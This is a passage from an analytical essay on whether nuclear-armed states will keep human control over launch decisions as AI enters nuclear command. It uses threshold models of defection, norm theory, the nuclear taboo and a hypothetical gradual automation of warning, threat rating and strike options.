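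In the new version, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers after the election and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of those responses and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Lowther and McGiffin expected this to encourage restraint.

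They presented this as a design that avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since a human chose every response beforehand. The president would have decided how to respond to a given kind of attack, but no human would have judged whether such an attack was under way, and false alarms make that the more dangerous judgement to get wrong. In automatic mode the system would have no human in the loop, and adopting it would be a defection. Their main safeguard is to require several algorithms of different design to agree before an assessment goes forward, with a person stepping in if they disagree. This would catch many errors, but algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks might all make the same mistake.

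The proposal also illustrates the security dilemma. Its purpose is defensive, to ensure the United States can always retaliate. But a Russian commander who heard that the American system was now automatic would have to worry that a sensor fault in the United States could destroy his country. He might well want a faster system of his own.

As an example of answering in kind, it fits less neatly. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who described Perimeter as improved and working, but they are responding mainly to faster missiles and larger arsenals. The United States has known about Perimeter for many years without copying it. By their own account, Washington instead used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. (By Schwartz and Horowitz's account, Perimeter also left the launch itself to a person, a lower-level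 official who received the authority if contact with the leadership failed.)

The US government has not taken up the idea either. In 2026, two years after the second article, it renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop. Schwartz and Horowitz, one of them a former Pentagon official, discuss the proposal and advise NATO countries to avoid automated launch systems. They prefer stronger second-strike forces, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. The articles show that some American specialists find the case for automation convincing, but so far they have not won over a government.

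### How one defector could bring down nine

So far the argument has concerned two or three rivals. A model of choices that depend on how many others make them can help show how restraint might collapse across all nine states. Schelling (1973) studied such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. His opening example was professional hockey players, most of whom played without helmets. One player said that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. In a footnote, Schelling observed that a person may prefer to carry a weapon only if everyone else does, and asked whether the same was true of countries and nuclear weapons.

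Schelling's simplest models treated everyone as identical, but *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives each person their own *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person does too. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people who might riot have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them set off the third. Eventually all 100 are rioting, although 99 of them would have stayed peaceful if no one else had rioted.

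The same mechanism can work with nine states. In this model, a state holds back from automating as long as

a + s(8 − m) ≥ p × m

Here m is how many of the other eight states have defected. The left side adds up what the state would lose by automating. Its own net loss, a, is the expense and the risk of accidents minus any military benefit, so a is negative if the benefit is larger. It would also lose an amount s of standing with each state that is still restrained. The right side is the pressure to automate, which is p for each defector.

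In this example, s is 1, p is 3, and the nine states have values of a from −12 to 22. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism and are not estimates for real countries. Each new defection shifts the balance by four units, because it adds three units of pressure and removes one unit of lost standing. The table lists the states in the order they defect.

| State | Own net loss from automating (a) | Others that have defected (m) | Total loss from automating | Pressure to automate | Choice |
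|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Defects |
| B | −6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Defects |
| C | −2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Defects |
| D | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | Defects |
| E | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 | Defects |
| F | 10 | 5 | 13 | 15 | Defects |
| G | 14 | 6 | 16 | 18 | Defects |
| H | 18 | 7 | 19 | 21 | Defects |
| I | 22 | 8 | 22 | 24 | Defects |

Only State A would defect while all the others are restrained, because it gains 12 from automating and loses 8 in standing. B and C would also gain something from automating, but less than they would lose in standing while the others are restrained. Once A has defected, B faces 3 units of pressure to automate, which exceeds its total loss of 1, so it defects too. B's defection then leads C to defect, and the process continues until all nine states have defected, ending with State I, which had the most to lose.

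Even if automating relieved a state of all the outside pressure, only A, B and C would end up better off than when everyone held back, with gains of 12, 6 and 2. The other six would lose 72 units between them. Nine automated arsenals would therefore not show that all nine governments had wanted them. As Granovetter warned, a collective outcome can be a poor guide to what the individuals preferred.

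The collapse depends on thresholds being spread evenly from 0 to 8, and small changes to the numbers can stop it early. In Granovetter's riot example, likewise, if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter breaks a window and nobody joins in.

### Whose defection matters

The main objection to the model is that it assumes every defector exerts the same pressure on every other state. If p is always 3, North Korean automation worries France as much as it worries the United States, and Israeli automation worries India as much as Pakistani automation does. No defence ministry assesses threats this way. Schelling acknowledged the same simplification in his own paper, where it did not matter which individuals had made a given choice.

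In computer simulations, Granovetter let people in his crowd of 100 pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. For most of the combinations he tried, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100. Chance had a similar effect, because a cascade that depends on every threshold in the sequence will usually stop at a missing one. If crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a large population with the same even spread of thresholds, about half of them would produce one rioter or none.

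The pessimist can reply that pressure can be unequal without being weaker. A rival's defection should weigh far more than the average defection, so a state may give in after just one. Restraint can then collapse from one rival to the next. Schelling described a similar collapse among people reading by lamplight, each of whom needs 100 watts. Each person's own lamp gives 60 watts, and each neighbour's lamp adds the equivalent of 30. In a circle, everyone has 120 watts and keeps their lamp on. In a straight line, the two people at the ends have only 90, so they switch off their lamps. That leaves their neighbours with 90 as well, and the lamps go off one after another until the whole row is dark, even though each person depended only on their own lamp and those next to them.

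Nuclear rivalries are similarly linked. Acton's *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War* maps which states try to deter which others and finds two triangles that include China, one with the United States and Russia and the other with India and Pakistan. Yuan's *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma* describes the result in southern Asia as a "strategic chain", in which one country's action can set off reactions in others. If the United States automated its launch decisions, China might respond to the United States, India to China, and Pakistan to India, even if Pakistan did not care much about the American decision itself.

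This reply supports only a narrower version of the argument. Acton expects the forces of Britain, France and North Korea to have little influence on how other countries' arsenals develop, and he finds that Israel is not part of any pair of states whose arsenals influence each other. If one of these four defected, other states would probably not follow, and the four might hold back even if the other five did not. Which state defects first therefore matters more than how many defect. The danger is still nearly as great, because the five states in the triangles hold most of the world's nuclear warheads.

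The smaller version of the argument still assumes that rivals copy one another, and the record on this is mixed. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) examined US, Russian and Chinese nuclear programmes since the Cold War and found that each country's programmes were mostly not motivated by build-ups in the other two. Theatre nuclear weapons, meant for use within a region, may be a limited exception. The brief nevertheless warned of a possible race in long-range weapons as China moves towards at least 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

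A pessimist could answer that warheads are a poor comparison, because a country that falls behind in warheads has years to catch up, while one with a slower command system might have only minutes in a crisis. That is reasonable, but it is a guess about how governments would behave, and the collapse of treaties on other weapons cannot settle it. If the three largest nuclear powers have mostly ignored one another's warheads, they might also ignore one another's software, and p would then be low even between rivals.

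## The case that partial restraint lasts

In the model of nine states, a government weighs pressure from defectors alongside its own net loss from automating (a) and the standing it would lose with the states that still hold back (s). People who think partial restraint can last have an argument about each of these losses. The self-interest argument is that leaders would lose so much by handing over launch authority that they will refuse to do it, whatever their rivals do. The norm argument is that people increasingly expect a responsible nuclear power to keep humans in control, so other governments would condemn a state that stopped doing so rather than copy it.

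### Leaders who keep the decision for themselves

Political leaders rarely give power away, and the decision to use nuclear weapons is probably the greatest power any of them holds. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, rests largely on this point. It argues that elected leaders would not defer to an AI even on a Supreme Court nomination, and that a leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would soon lose office.

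Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to share the decision. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch. A US Air Force think tank reached the same conclusion, according to the Washington Times (2024), and thought China's regional military commands probably had no say in nuclear strikes. A leader who excludes his own generals from the decision seems unlikely to give software a role in it. The AI Frontiers article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a military might not advertise such a project.

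On this view, Xi and Biden found it easy to affirm human control in 2024 because neither would ever have considered giving it up. A leader who gives up nothing by keeping a promise has little reason to break it, even if a rival decides to automate, though sceptics usually treat promises that are easy to make as worthless.

Nuclear forces may also need automation less than conventional ones do. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of them moving, and AI helped find them. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly choose large targets in advance. Nuclear organisations also face what the political scientist Scott Sagan called the "always-never dilemma". They must always be ready to launch on order and never launch without one. Automation might help them stay ready, but one error could cause a launch nobody ordered. Horowitz, Scharre and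 Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to be early adopters of machine learning for nuclear operations.

If these arguments are right, a is high for most states. In the model, a state whose a is 24 or more would hold back even if all eight others had defected. Much lower values can also stop the cascade. Suppose State C's a rises from −2 to 2, perhaps because its leader values his own authority a little more. State A still defects and B still follows. C would now lose a total of 8 by automating and faces only 6 units of pressure, so it holds back. D has the same numbers and also holds back, as do the other five states, which would lose more. The regime is then divided but stable, with two defectors and seven restrained states.

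The margin is small, however. If State E then defected for an unrelated reason, such as a coup or wartime panic, C and D would each face 9 units of pressure against a loss of 7. Both would defect, and the remaining states would follow.

### Whose power the machine takes

The self-interest argument depends on automation taking power from the leader, but automation can also take power from everyone below him. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a similar point about China, North Korea and Pakistan. A dictator who fears that his generals will replace him may trust software more than he trusts them.

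Such a system could leave the leader's authority intact while removing the officers who might question a mistaken order. It would break the American promise to keep a human in the loop for executing decisions, but not the affirmation Xi made with Biden, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Self-interest could therefore lead a state to keep one human at the top while removing human control further down.

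Leaders have also delegated nuclear authority before. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, President Eisenhower and others authorised military commanders to use nuclear weapons in urgent situations when they could not reach the president. Although Eisenhower was trusting people he could dismiss, a leader gives up little by delegating authority for a time when he expects to be dead or out of contact, because he could not use it then anyway. The Soviet Perimeter system covered the same situation. A leader's self-interest is therefore a better safeguard against a machine that could start a nuclear war than against one that would retaliate after an attack on the capital.

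A state's net loss from automating can also change. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, such as the United States, to see few advantages in automation. States with less secure arsenals may accept more risk. If a rival became better at finding a country's submarines or mobile missiles, that country's leader might decide that automation was worth it, even if he valued his authority as much as ever. Restraint would then no longer be the better choice "whatever rivals do", even if no rival had automated anything.

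### Why leaders still want the advice

A leader who would never let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons may still want its help in deciding. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) writes that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems to gain a "decision advantage". He warns that commanders under pressure might choose from menus of algorithm-generated options and overlook more creative solutions.

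Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, for example on cybersecurity. China may have a stronger motive to use AI in nuclear operations. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, finds that Beijing's move toward a launch-on-warning posture gives it more reason to use AI to process warning data. Chinese experts are debating the dangers of doing so.

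Self-interest offers little protection here, because each new tool seems to make the leader more powerful. Faster summaries and clearer warnings seem to help him, and nobody has to ask him to give anything up. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a discussion whose participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in nuclear command. A government could therefore add one tool after another without ever considering how much judgement it had handed over.

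The AI Frontiers author replies that no leader would blindly follow an AI's advice against his own judgement. This is probably true of leaders who have had time to form a judgement. But a president with minutes to decide knows little beyond what the warning system shows. In 2003, crews of the US Patriot air defence system in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans had the final authority to fire. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Heads of state may be more self-assured than missile crews, but they have far less practice with the equipment.

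### How a promise becomes a norm

A norm could in principle protect more than launch authority, because it depends on what others expect and not only on what a leader wants for himself. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Here the identity is that of a responsible nuclear power. They describe three stages in a norm's life.

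A norm first *emerges* when committed people persuade some governments to adopt it. The rule that armies should spare medical staff and the wounded, for example, goes back to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it *cascades*. Those states press the rest to conform, and governments go along because they want legitimacy, acceptance or esteem. In the last stage, states *internalise* the norm and stop debating it.

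Women's suffrage shows how abrupt the change between stages can be. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for 20 countries to let women vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years, many without any domestic pressure. As in Granovetter's riot, each new participant makes others more likely to join, but here they are accepting a standard instead of breaking one.

Finnemore and Sikkink find that a norm cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Human control of nuclear weapons seems to have passed that mark, since 118 of the UN's 193 members voted for the December 2025 resolution. But Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are *critical*, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Here these are the nine states with nuclear weapons, and none of them voted for the resolution. The norm seems to be still emerging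 among these nine, although it is cascading among other states.

A norm of human control may already influence the nuclear powers. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify their actions. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a developing norm against them. Similarly, France, Britain and the United States voted against the UN resolution but restated their commitment to human control in the same speech. Lowther and McGiffin also deny that their "dead hand" gives AI decision-making authority, which they would hardly need to do if nobody objected to machines deciding.

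Such expectations probably affect some countries more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments insecure about their international status to embrace new norms most eagerly. India, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, may fit this description. North Korea is probably less affected because it has much less standing to lose.

### The nuclear taboo as a precedent

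The best example of lasting nuclear restraint is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), attributes much of this to a *nuclear taboo*, a widespread revulsion toward nuclear weapons, even small ones. Some American officials once thought it plausible to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in limited wars, but Tannenwald argues that this later became practically unthinkable.

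The taboo took time to develop. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, dates it to the 1950s and 1960s, when atmospheric tests and memories of Hiroshima reminded people that nuclear weapons were different from other arms. No comparable disaster has turned people against automated launch. The public's ideas about it come mostly from films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Terminator*. These may be enough to make automated launch unpopular, but they are a weaker basis for a taboo than Hiroshima.

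Scholars also disagree about how much of the restraint comes from the taboo, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the evidence. In Tannenwald's account of the Korean War, concern about public reactions at home and abroad held Eisenhower back, even though many in his administration believed atomic weapons could stop the Chinese counteroffensive. A simpler explanation is that leaders fear retaliation or setting a precedent that others will later use against them.

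Surveys have not settled how much norms restrain the public. In an experiment about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda, Press, Sagan and Valentino found that moral norms did little to restrain Americans. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the experiment with variations that tested people's knowledge of international law, and found that norms against attacking civilians had a significant effect. A scholar on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money reports a more recent poll in which significant numbers of Americans with military training regarded nuclear use as a war crime.

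Whether fear or revulsion explains most of the restraint in using nuclear weapons since 1945 matters for AI, because fear of retaliation would not carry over. A government that drops a nuclear bomb on a nuclear-armed rival can expect one in return, but nobody is likely to bomb a country for installing launch software. The nuclear taboo is therefore a poor precedent for human control if it rests mostly on fear, and a better one if it rests on revulsion.

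The taboo may also be weaker than it was, although *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) still counts it among the intact pillars of the nuclear order. Tannenwald herself warned in 2018, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, that the wider set of nuclear norms was beginning to unravel. *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (Donlevy, 2026) says the United States seems to be returning to tactical nuclear weapons, most of which it gave up in the 1990s.

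### What a stronger norm does to the model

A stronger norm raises s, the standing a state loses with each state that is still restrained. Suppose s doubles from 1 to 2 and everything else in the original example stays the same. State A, the only one that was willing to go first, would gain 12 from automating and lose 16 in standing, so it holds back and nobody defects. If A defected anyway, perhaps under a reckless new leader, nobody would copy it, because B, the next most willing, would have a total loss of 8 and face only 3 units of pressure. A would also have a reason to reverse its decision.

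The opposite outcome is also possible with the same numbers. If all nine states had already automated, no restrained state would be left to disapprove, so a state would lose no standing by automating. The pressure on each state would be 24, more than even State I would lose.

| State | Total loss from automating if nobody else has (pressure 0) | Total loss from automating if everyone else has (pressure 24) |
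|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −12 |
| B | 10 | −6 |
| C | 14 | −2 |
| D | 18 | 2 |
| E | 22 | 6 |
| F | 26 | 10 |
| G | 30 | 14 |
| H | 34 | 18 |
| I | 38 | 22 |

Every loss in the middle column is above 0, so no state would be the first to automate. Every figure in the right-hand column is below 24, so no state would be the first to stop. The same nine governments, with the same interests and dislike of automation, could therefore remain in either situation indefinitely, depending on where they start.

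This favours the optimist for now, since all nine states appear to be starting from restraint. It also means condemnation is much better at keeping states in restraint than at bringing them back to it. To restore restraint, states would have to act together. If G, H and I all returned to it at the same time, they would have just enough reason to stay, and the other six would follow one by one. In practice, each of the three would first have to believe that the other two had switched their systems off.

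### After the first breach

Nobody has broken the nuclear taboo since 1945, so evidence of how a norm fares after a violation has to come from other norms. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) examine four that scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the requirement to declare war. They argue that states modified or replaced these norms rather than simply dropping them, and that norms can survive even widespread violations because they belong to larger sets of rules and beliefs.

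Those connections could also spread damage from one norm to another. CSIS's *House of Cards?*, a study of the norms against nuclear use, testing and proliferation, warns that weakening one could set off a cascade that endangers the others. Both views may be right, since a norm can draw support from related norms when a single state breaks it and lose that support when several norms weaken at once. A human-control norm would be maturing at a bad time for such support, with New START gone and the great powers adding to their arsenals.

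A norm can also survive in a weaker form. In the "war on terror", the United States did not openly reject the norm against torture, but it narrowed the definition of torture and made exceptions. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, studied six norms to see what happens when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. They found that precise norms tend to die if the wider setting is changing, because nobody can reinterpret them to fit, while vague norms in stable settings survive with a narrower meaning.

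The norm of human control is vague, but its setting is changing quickly, so it fits neither pattern exactly. Reinterpretation still looks more likely than open rejection. A government under pressure to automate could keep promising human control but decide that one officer watching a screen was enough. Percy and Sandholtz could fairly say that the norm had survived, but a rival that feared an accidental launch would be no safer.

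### A breach people can recognise

Other governments can condemn a violation only if they recognise it as one. Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion in a war for anything else, which helps explain why the taboo on using nuclear weapons is so effective. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms work better than ambiguous ones. They also observe that writing a norm into international rules helps establish what counts as a violation.

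Human control lacks such rules, and the technology is new. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview published by the University of California institute IGCC, Larkin observes that arguments over norms are often most extreme when uncertainty is high, as it is with new technology. If China let software choose which strike option its leader saw first, Washington might call this a breach, while Beijing might defend it as good staff work. Other countries would probably side with their allies. How much standing a state lost by automating would then depend on its alliances, and s could be close to zero for a state with loyal allies.

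The optimist's best reply is that a government that automated launch authority for deterrence would have to reveal the system, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, because automatic retaliation can deter only an enemy who knows about it. Other governments might therefore learn of the most dangerous kind of defection and have something definite to condemn. But a ruler who automated because he feared a coup, or a general staff that wanted faster warning, would have no such reason to tell anyone.

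Another reply is to make the standard measurable. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states go beyond promising human oversight and set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch. This limit would cover warning software as well as launch authority, and a state could exceed it even with a human at every step. But engineers would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, in systems that rivals are not allowed to inspect. Two governments could easily produce very different estimates for the same software.

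## The case that the promises are too vague to break

A sceptic doubts the assumption, shared by the pessimist and the optimist, that nuclear-armed states are restraining their use of AI. None of the seven governments that promise human control has said precisely what that means, and China's promise covers only the final decision. On this view, a government gives up very little by keeping the promise, and could automate most of its nuclear work without breaking it.

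### Four small steps

Limit-testing works because each step looks like an improvement to office work. In a hypothetical country, four groups could each notice a false alarm: the analysts who read the sensor data, the officers who rate the threat, the planners who prepare the options, and the leader and his closest advisers. Over about ten years, the government brings AI into each group's work.

A state might begin by letting AI filter its missile warnings. The software would discard alerts that it classes as forest fires or space launches, and analysts would look at the rest. Nobody would object, because no team could study every alert closely.

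Next, AI rates the threat from each remaining alert, and the warning officers confirm the rating. They may overrule it, but on the American timeline they have only until minute four, and an officer who disagrees with the software must explain why.

AI then drafts the options by matching the attack to several responses and estimating how many people each would kill. The planners can check every option, but they have little time to think of one the software left out.

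Finally, AI sets the default by showing the leader one recommended strike, already selected, beside a countdown. He can ask for alternatives, but that takes minutes he may not have, so he approves the strike, and a person has still authorised the launch.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the danger can build up. Suppose that each group, judging independently, would catch half of all false alarms, so that one in 16 gets past all four. Suppose also that the software is exactly as good as the people it replaces, but that one model does all the work, so an alarm that fools it once fools it every time. Replacing the analysts changes nothing. Once the warning officers simply confirm the model's rating, one false alarm in eight gets through. It becomes one in four when the planners rely on the model too, and one in two when the leader approves the default without question. The risk has grown eightfold,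 though no single step more than doubled it. (These numbers are invented. A model that caught about 94 per cent of false alarms by itself would do as well as the four groups together.)

It is hard to say at which step human control was lost. The ranking may matter more than the default, because the leader's belief that an attack is under way depends on it. If he asks his senior commander why the rating is high, the commander may only be able to answer that the software rated it so. The default means the leader no longer really chooses between responses, but US presidents already choose from a short list that other people wrote. A reasonable test of human control is whether anyone involved still has grounds for disagreeing with the machine that did not come from the machine, and a country could fail it without removing a single officer.

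The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, also says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need AI to keep up.

### How each government could answer

Each government could defend most of these steps under its own promise. The table gives the answers a government's lawyers might offer, which are based on a lenient reading of each promise.

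| Promise | AI filters warnings | AI ranks threats | AI drafts options | AI sets the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | Kept if a person reviews the remaining alerts | Kept if an officer confirms the rating | Kept if a planner checks the list | Kept, because the president approves |
| United Kingdom and France (2022) | Depends on whether filtering is "critical" | Doubtful if officers only confirm | Doubtful if planners only confirm | Doubtful, because the recommendation informs the decision |
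| Russia (2026) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Doubtful, because the human role may no longer be "decisive" |
| China (2024) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Kept, because the leader approves |
| India (2026) | Probably not covered | Covered if the rating changes the alert level | Unclear | Kept, because the leader approves |
| Pakistan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful, if "meaningful" control requires a real choice |
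| Israel and North Korea | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise |

No step clearly breaks any of the promises. The British and French wording comes closest to forbidding a step, because it requires both control and involvement. An officer who confirms a rating he cannot check is involved but hardly in control. Even so, the two governments would decide for themselves whether they had kept their promises.

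If the recommended strike went ahead unless the leader cancelled it, he would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", which would break the American and Chinese promises on almost any reading.

The UN resolution of December 2025 is stricter than most of the national promises. It asks nuclear-weapon states to rule out letting software "autonomously initiate decisions". Software that set the confidence rating would arguably do this, because it could bring in the president. But the resolution does not define human control either. Switzerland, which voted for it, complained that the text left out what is specific to ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts.

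### What is known about AI in nuclear command

The United States has said the most in public about its plans. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of US nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the passage at length. Cotton asked for data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that little AI was in place. A few lines later he promised to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions. As the sceptic would expect, he apparently saw no conflict between speeding up decisions and keeping that promise.

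Six months later, Shanahan saw no sign of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command, but he still called indirect integration "all but certain". He quoted the same testimony, but without the sentence about nuclear systems architecture. The two accounts are compatible if Cotton meant tools that support the nuclear network without being part of it. It is unclear where that network ends, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems within it and many ordinary military systems can feed it information.

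China has published nothing comparable. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses, according to RSIS. But RSIS also reports that both China and the United States have been exploring AI for nuclear command, and that Chinese experts debate its use in situational awareness, missile guidance and targeting. This is an outside reading of Chinese policy, not an announcement by Beijing.

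Russia's official papers discuss military AI in general and say little about its nuclear forces. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia reported that in 2022 it had adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons. The submission also lists ways to reduce the risks of military AI, including giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions. Russia therefore counts such decision support as a safeguard, although the sceptic sees it as the way a state gradually loses control.

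Most of what outsiders believe about the three countries comes from what their officers and scholars write. The Observer Research Foundation reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. She found American, Chinese and Russian sources all discussing AI for early warning, command and targeting. The Russian sources went furthest, describing AI as already supporting day-to-day decisions and combat management, and as useful in planning retaliation. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, also argues that AI could strengthen nuclear command and make retaliation inevitable. These writings show which uses of AI specialists find attractive, but militaries may never build them.

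Some advocates of arms control make stronger claims. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, and Kimball sees a race among the three militaries. Neither names a nuclear system that uses AI, and the Initiative's examples come from conventional fighting in Ukraine and Iran. They may well still be right, since governments would keep such systems secret. But the public evidence consists of an American plan and Chinese and Russian interest, and it does not show that any of the three countries has taken any particular step of the four.

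### Why Russia rejects the usual terms

A clearer promise would need agreed terms, and Russia has objected to most of those proposed. In a 2025 submission, it called "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases inappropriate, arguing that they have little to do with law and only politicise the discussion. In a June 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) made a similar complaint about "responsible" use of AI, a phrase that Western governments favour. It asked who would judge whether a state was responsible, and by what criteria. It suspected that a few leading countries wanted rules that would restrain others but not themselves.

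In the working paper, Russia also calls it premature to discuss bans or restrictions before states agree on a basic vocabulary, including what AI is. Both papers concern military AI in general, but according to the United Nations transcript, Russia gave the same reason for voting against the resolution on nuclear command and added that commitments without agreed terms would invite "varied interpretations".

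These objections reflect a different idea of control. Russia holds that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that control need not be direct. In its view, a state can also exercise control by making a system more reliable, limiting its targets and area of operation, testing it in realistic conditions, training its operators, or supervising its manufacture. By that standard, a weapon could be under human control because engineers had tested it well, even if nobody was watching when it fired. The 2025 submission does require that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" be able to intervene, but that system could presumably be another machine.

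Russia has not said that it applies this idea to nuclear weapons, and its doctrine gives the decision on nuclear use to the president. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter commentary on Russia's report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, quotes the report as calling decisive human involvement "an absolute constant" amid technological change. That phrase is closer to a lasting promise than the rest of the wording suggests.

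The 2025 submission adds that AI weapons can avoid errors caused by an operator's mental state or moral, religious and ethical attitudes. This might be an advantage in shooting down drones, but in a nuclear command, an officer's reluctance to believe that an attack has begun may keep a false alarm from leading to a launch.

Russia is right that the terms are unclear, and the Swiss complaint shows that supporters of the resolution saw the problem too. But Russia's conditions are very hard to meet. It wants agreement on terms before any limits, rejects many of the terms that others propose, and prefers forums that decide by consensus, where it could block the result. Its own phrase, "decisive human involvement", is no more precise than "meaningful human control". *Messages from Moscow* expressed hope that the phrase might open the way to agreement at the 2026 review conference. Instead, according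 to InDepthNews (2026), Russia was the only state to oppose language on AI in nuclear command, and the language was dropped from the draft.

Russia is not the only country to have left the subject vague. Shanahan points out that an early draft of a US-led declaration on responsible military AI promised human control over all critical nuclear actions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

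### Why easy agreements have good records

No nuclear-armed state is known to have broken its promise of human control, but a similar debate about treaties gives reason to doubt that this shows the promise works. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. Those scholars blamed most breaches on ambiguous texts, limited capacity or changing circumstances, and recommended consultation and technical help instead of sanctions.

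Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who has cut the music budget. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and the orchestras in both make about equally few mistakes. Her own orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to be broken.

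The important measure of an agreement is therefore its *depth*, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one example from the paper, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

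Several famous arms agreements were shallow in this sense, because the countries that signed them did not have to change their plans much to comply. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

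The promise of human control also looks shallow, at least on launch authority. Leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the decision, as the optimist argues, so most would probably keep it without any promise. On warning and planning, the promises are more vague than shallow. A state might depart from them a good deal without anyone being able to show it. In both cases, the state would avoid any proven violation without making a real sacrifice.

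### How a shallow agreement can deepen

Defenders of modest promises reply that demanding agreements often begin as easy ones. Trade is their best example. Under the original world trade rules, a government could veto a ruling against it. When governments made deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made rulings take effect automatically unless every member rejected them. Downs and colleagues present this as evidence for their own view, since commitments deepened only as enforcement grew stronger.

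Rules on oil pollution at sea show how much the form of a rule can matter. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge, yet discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. The tanks were expensive, but compliance became almost perfect because a detained ship lost its owner around $20,000 a day. Foreign inspectors cannot check a nuclear command system in this way, and no authority could take it out of service for a violation.

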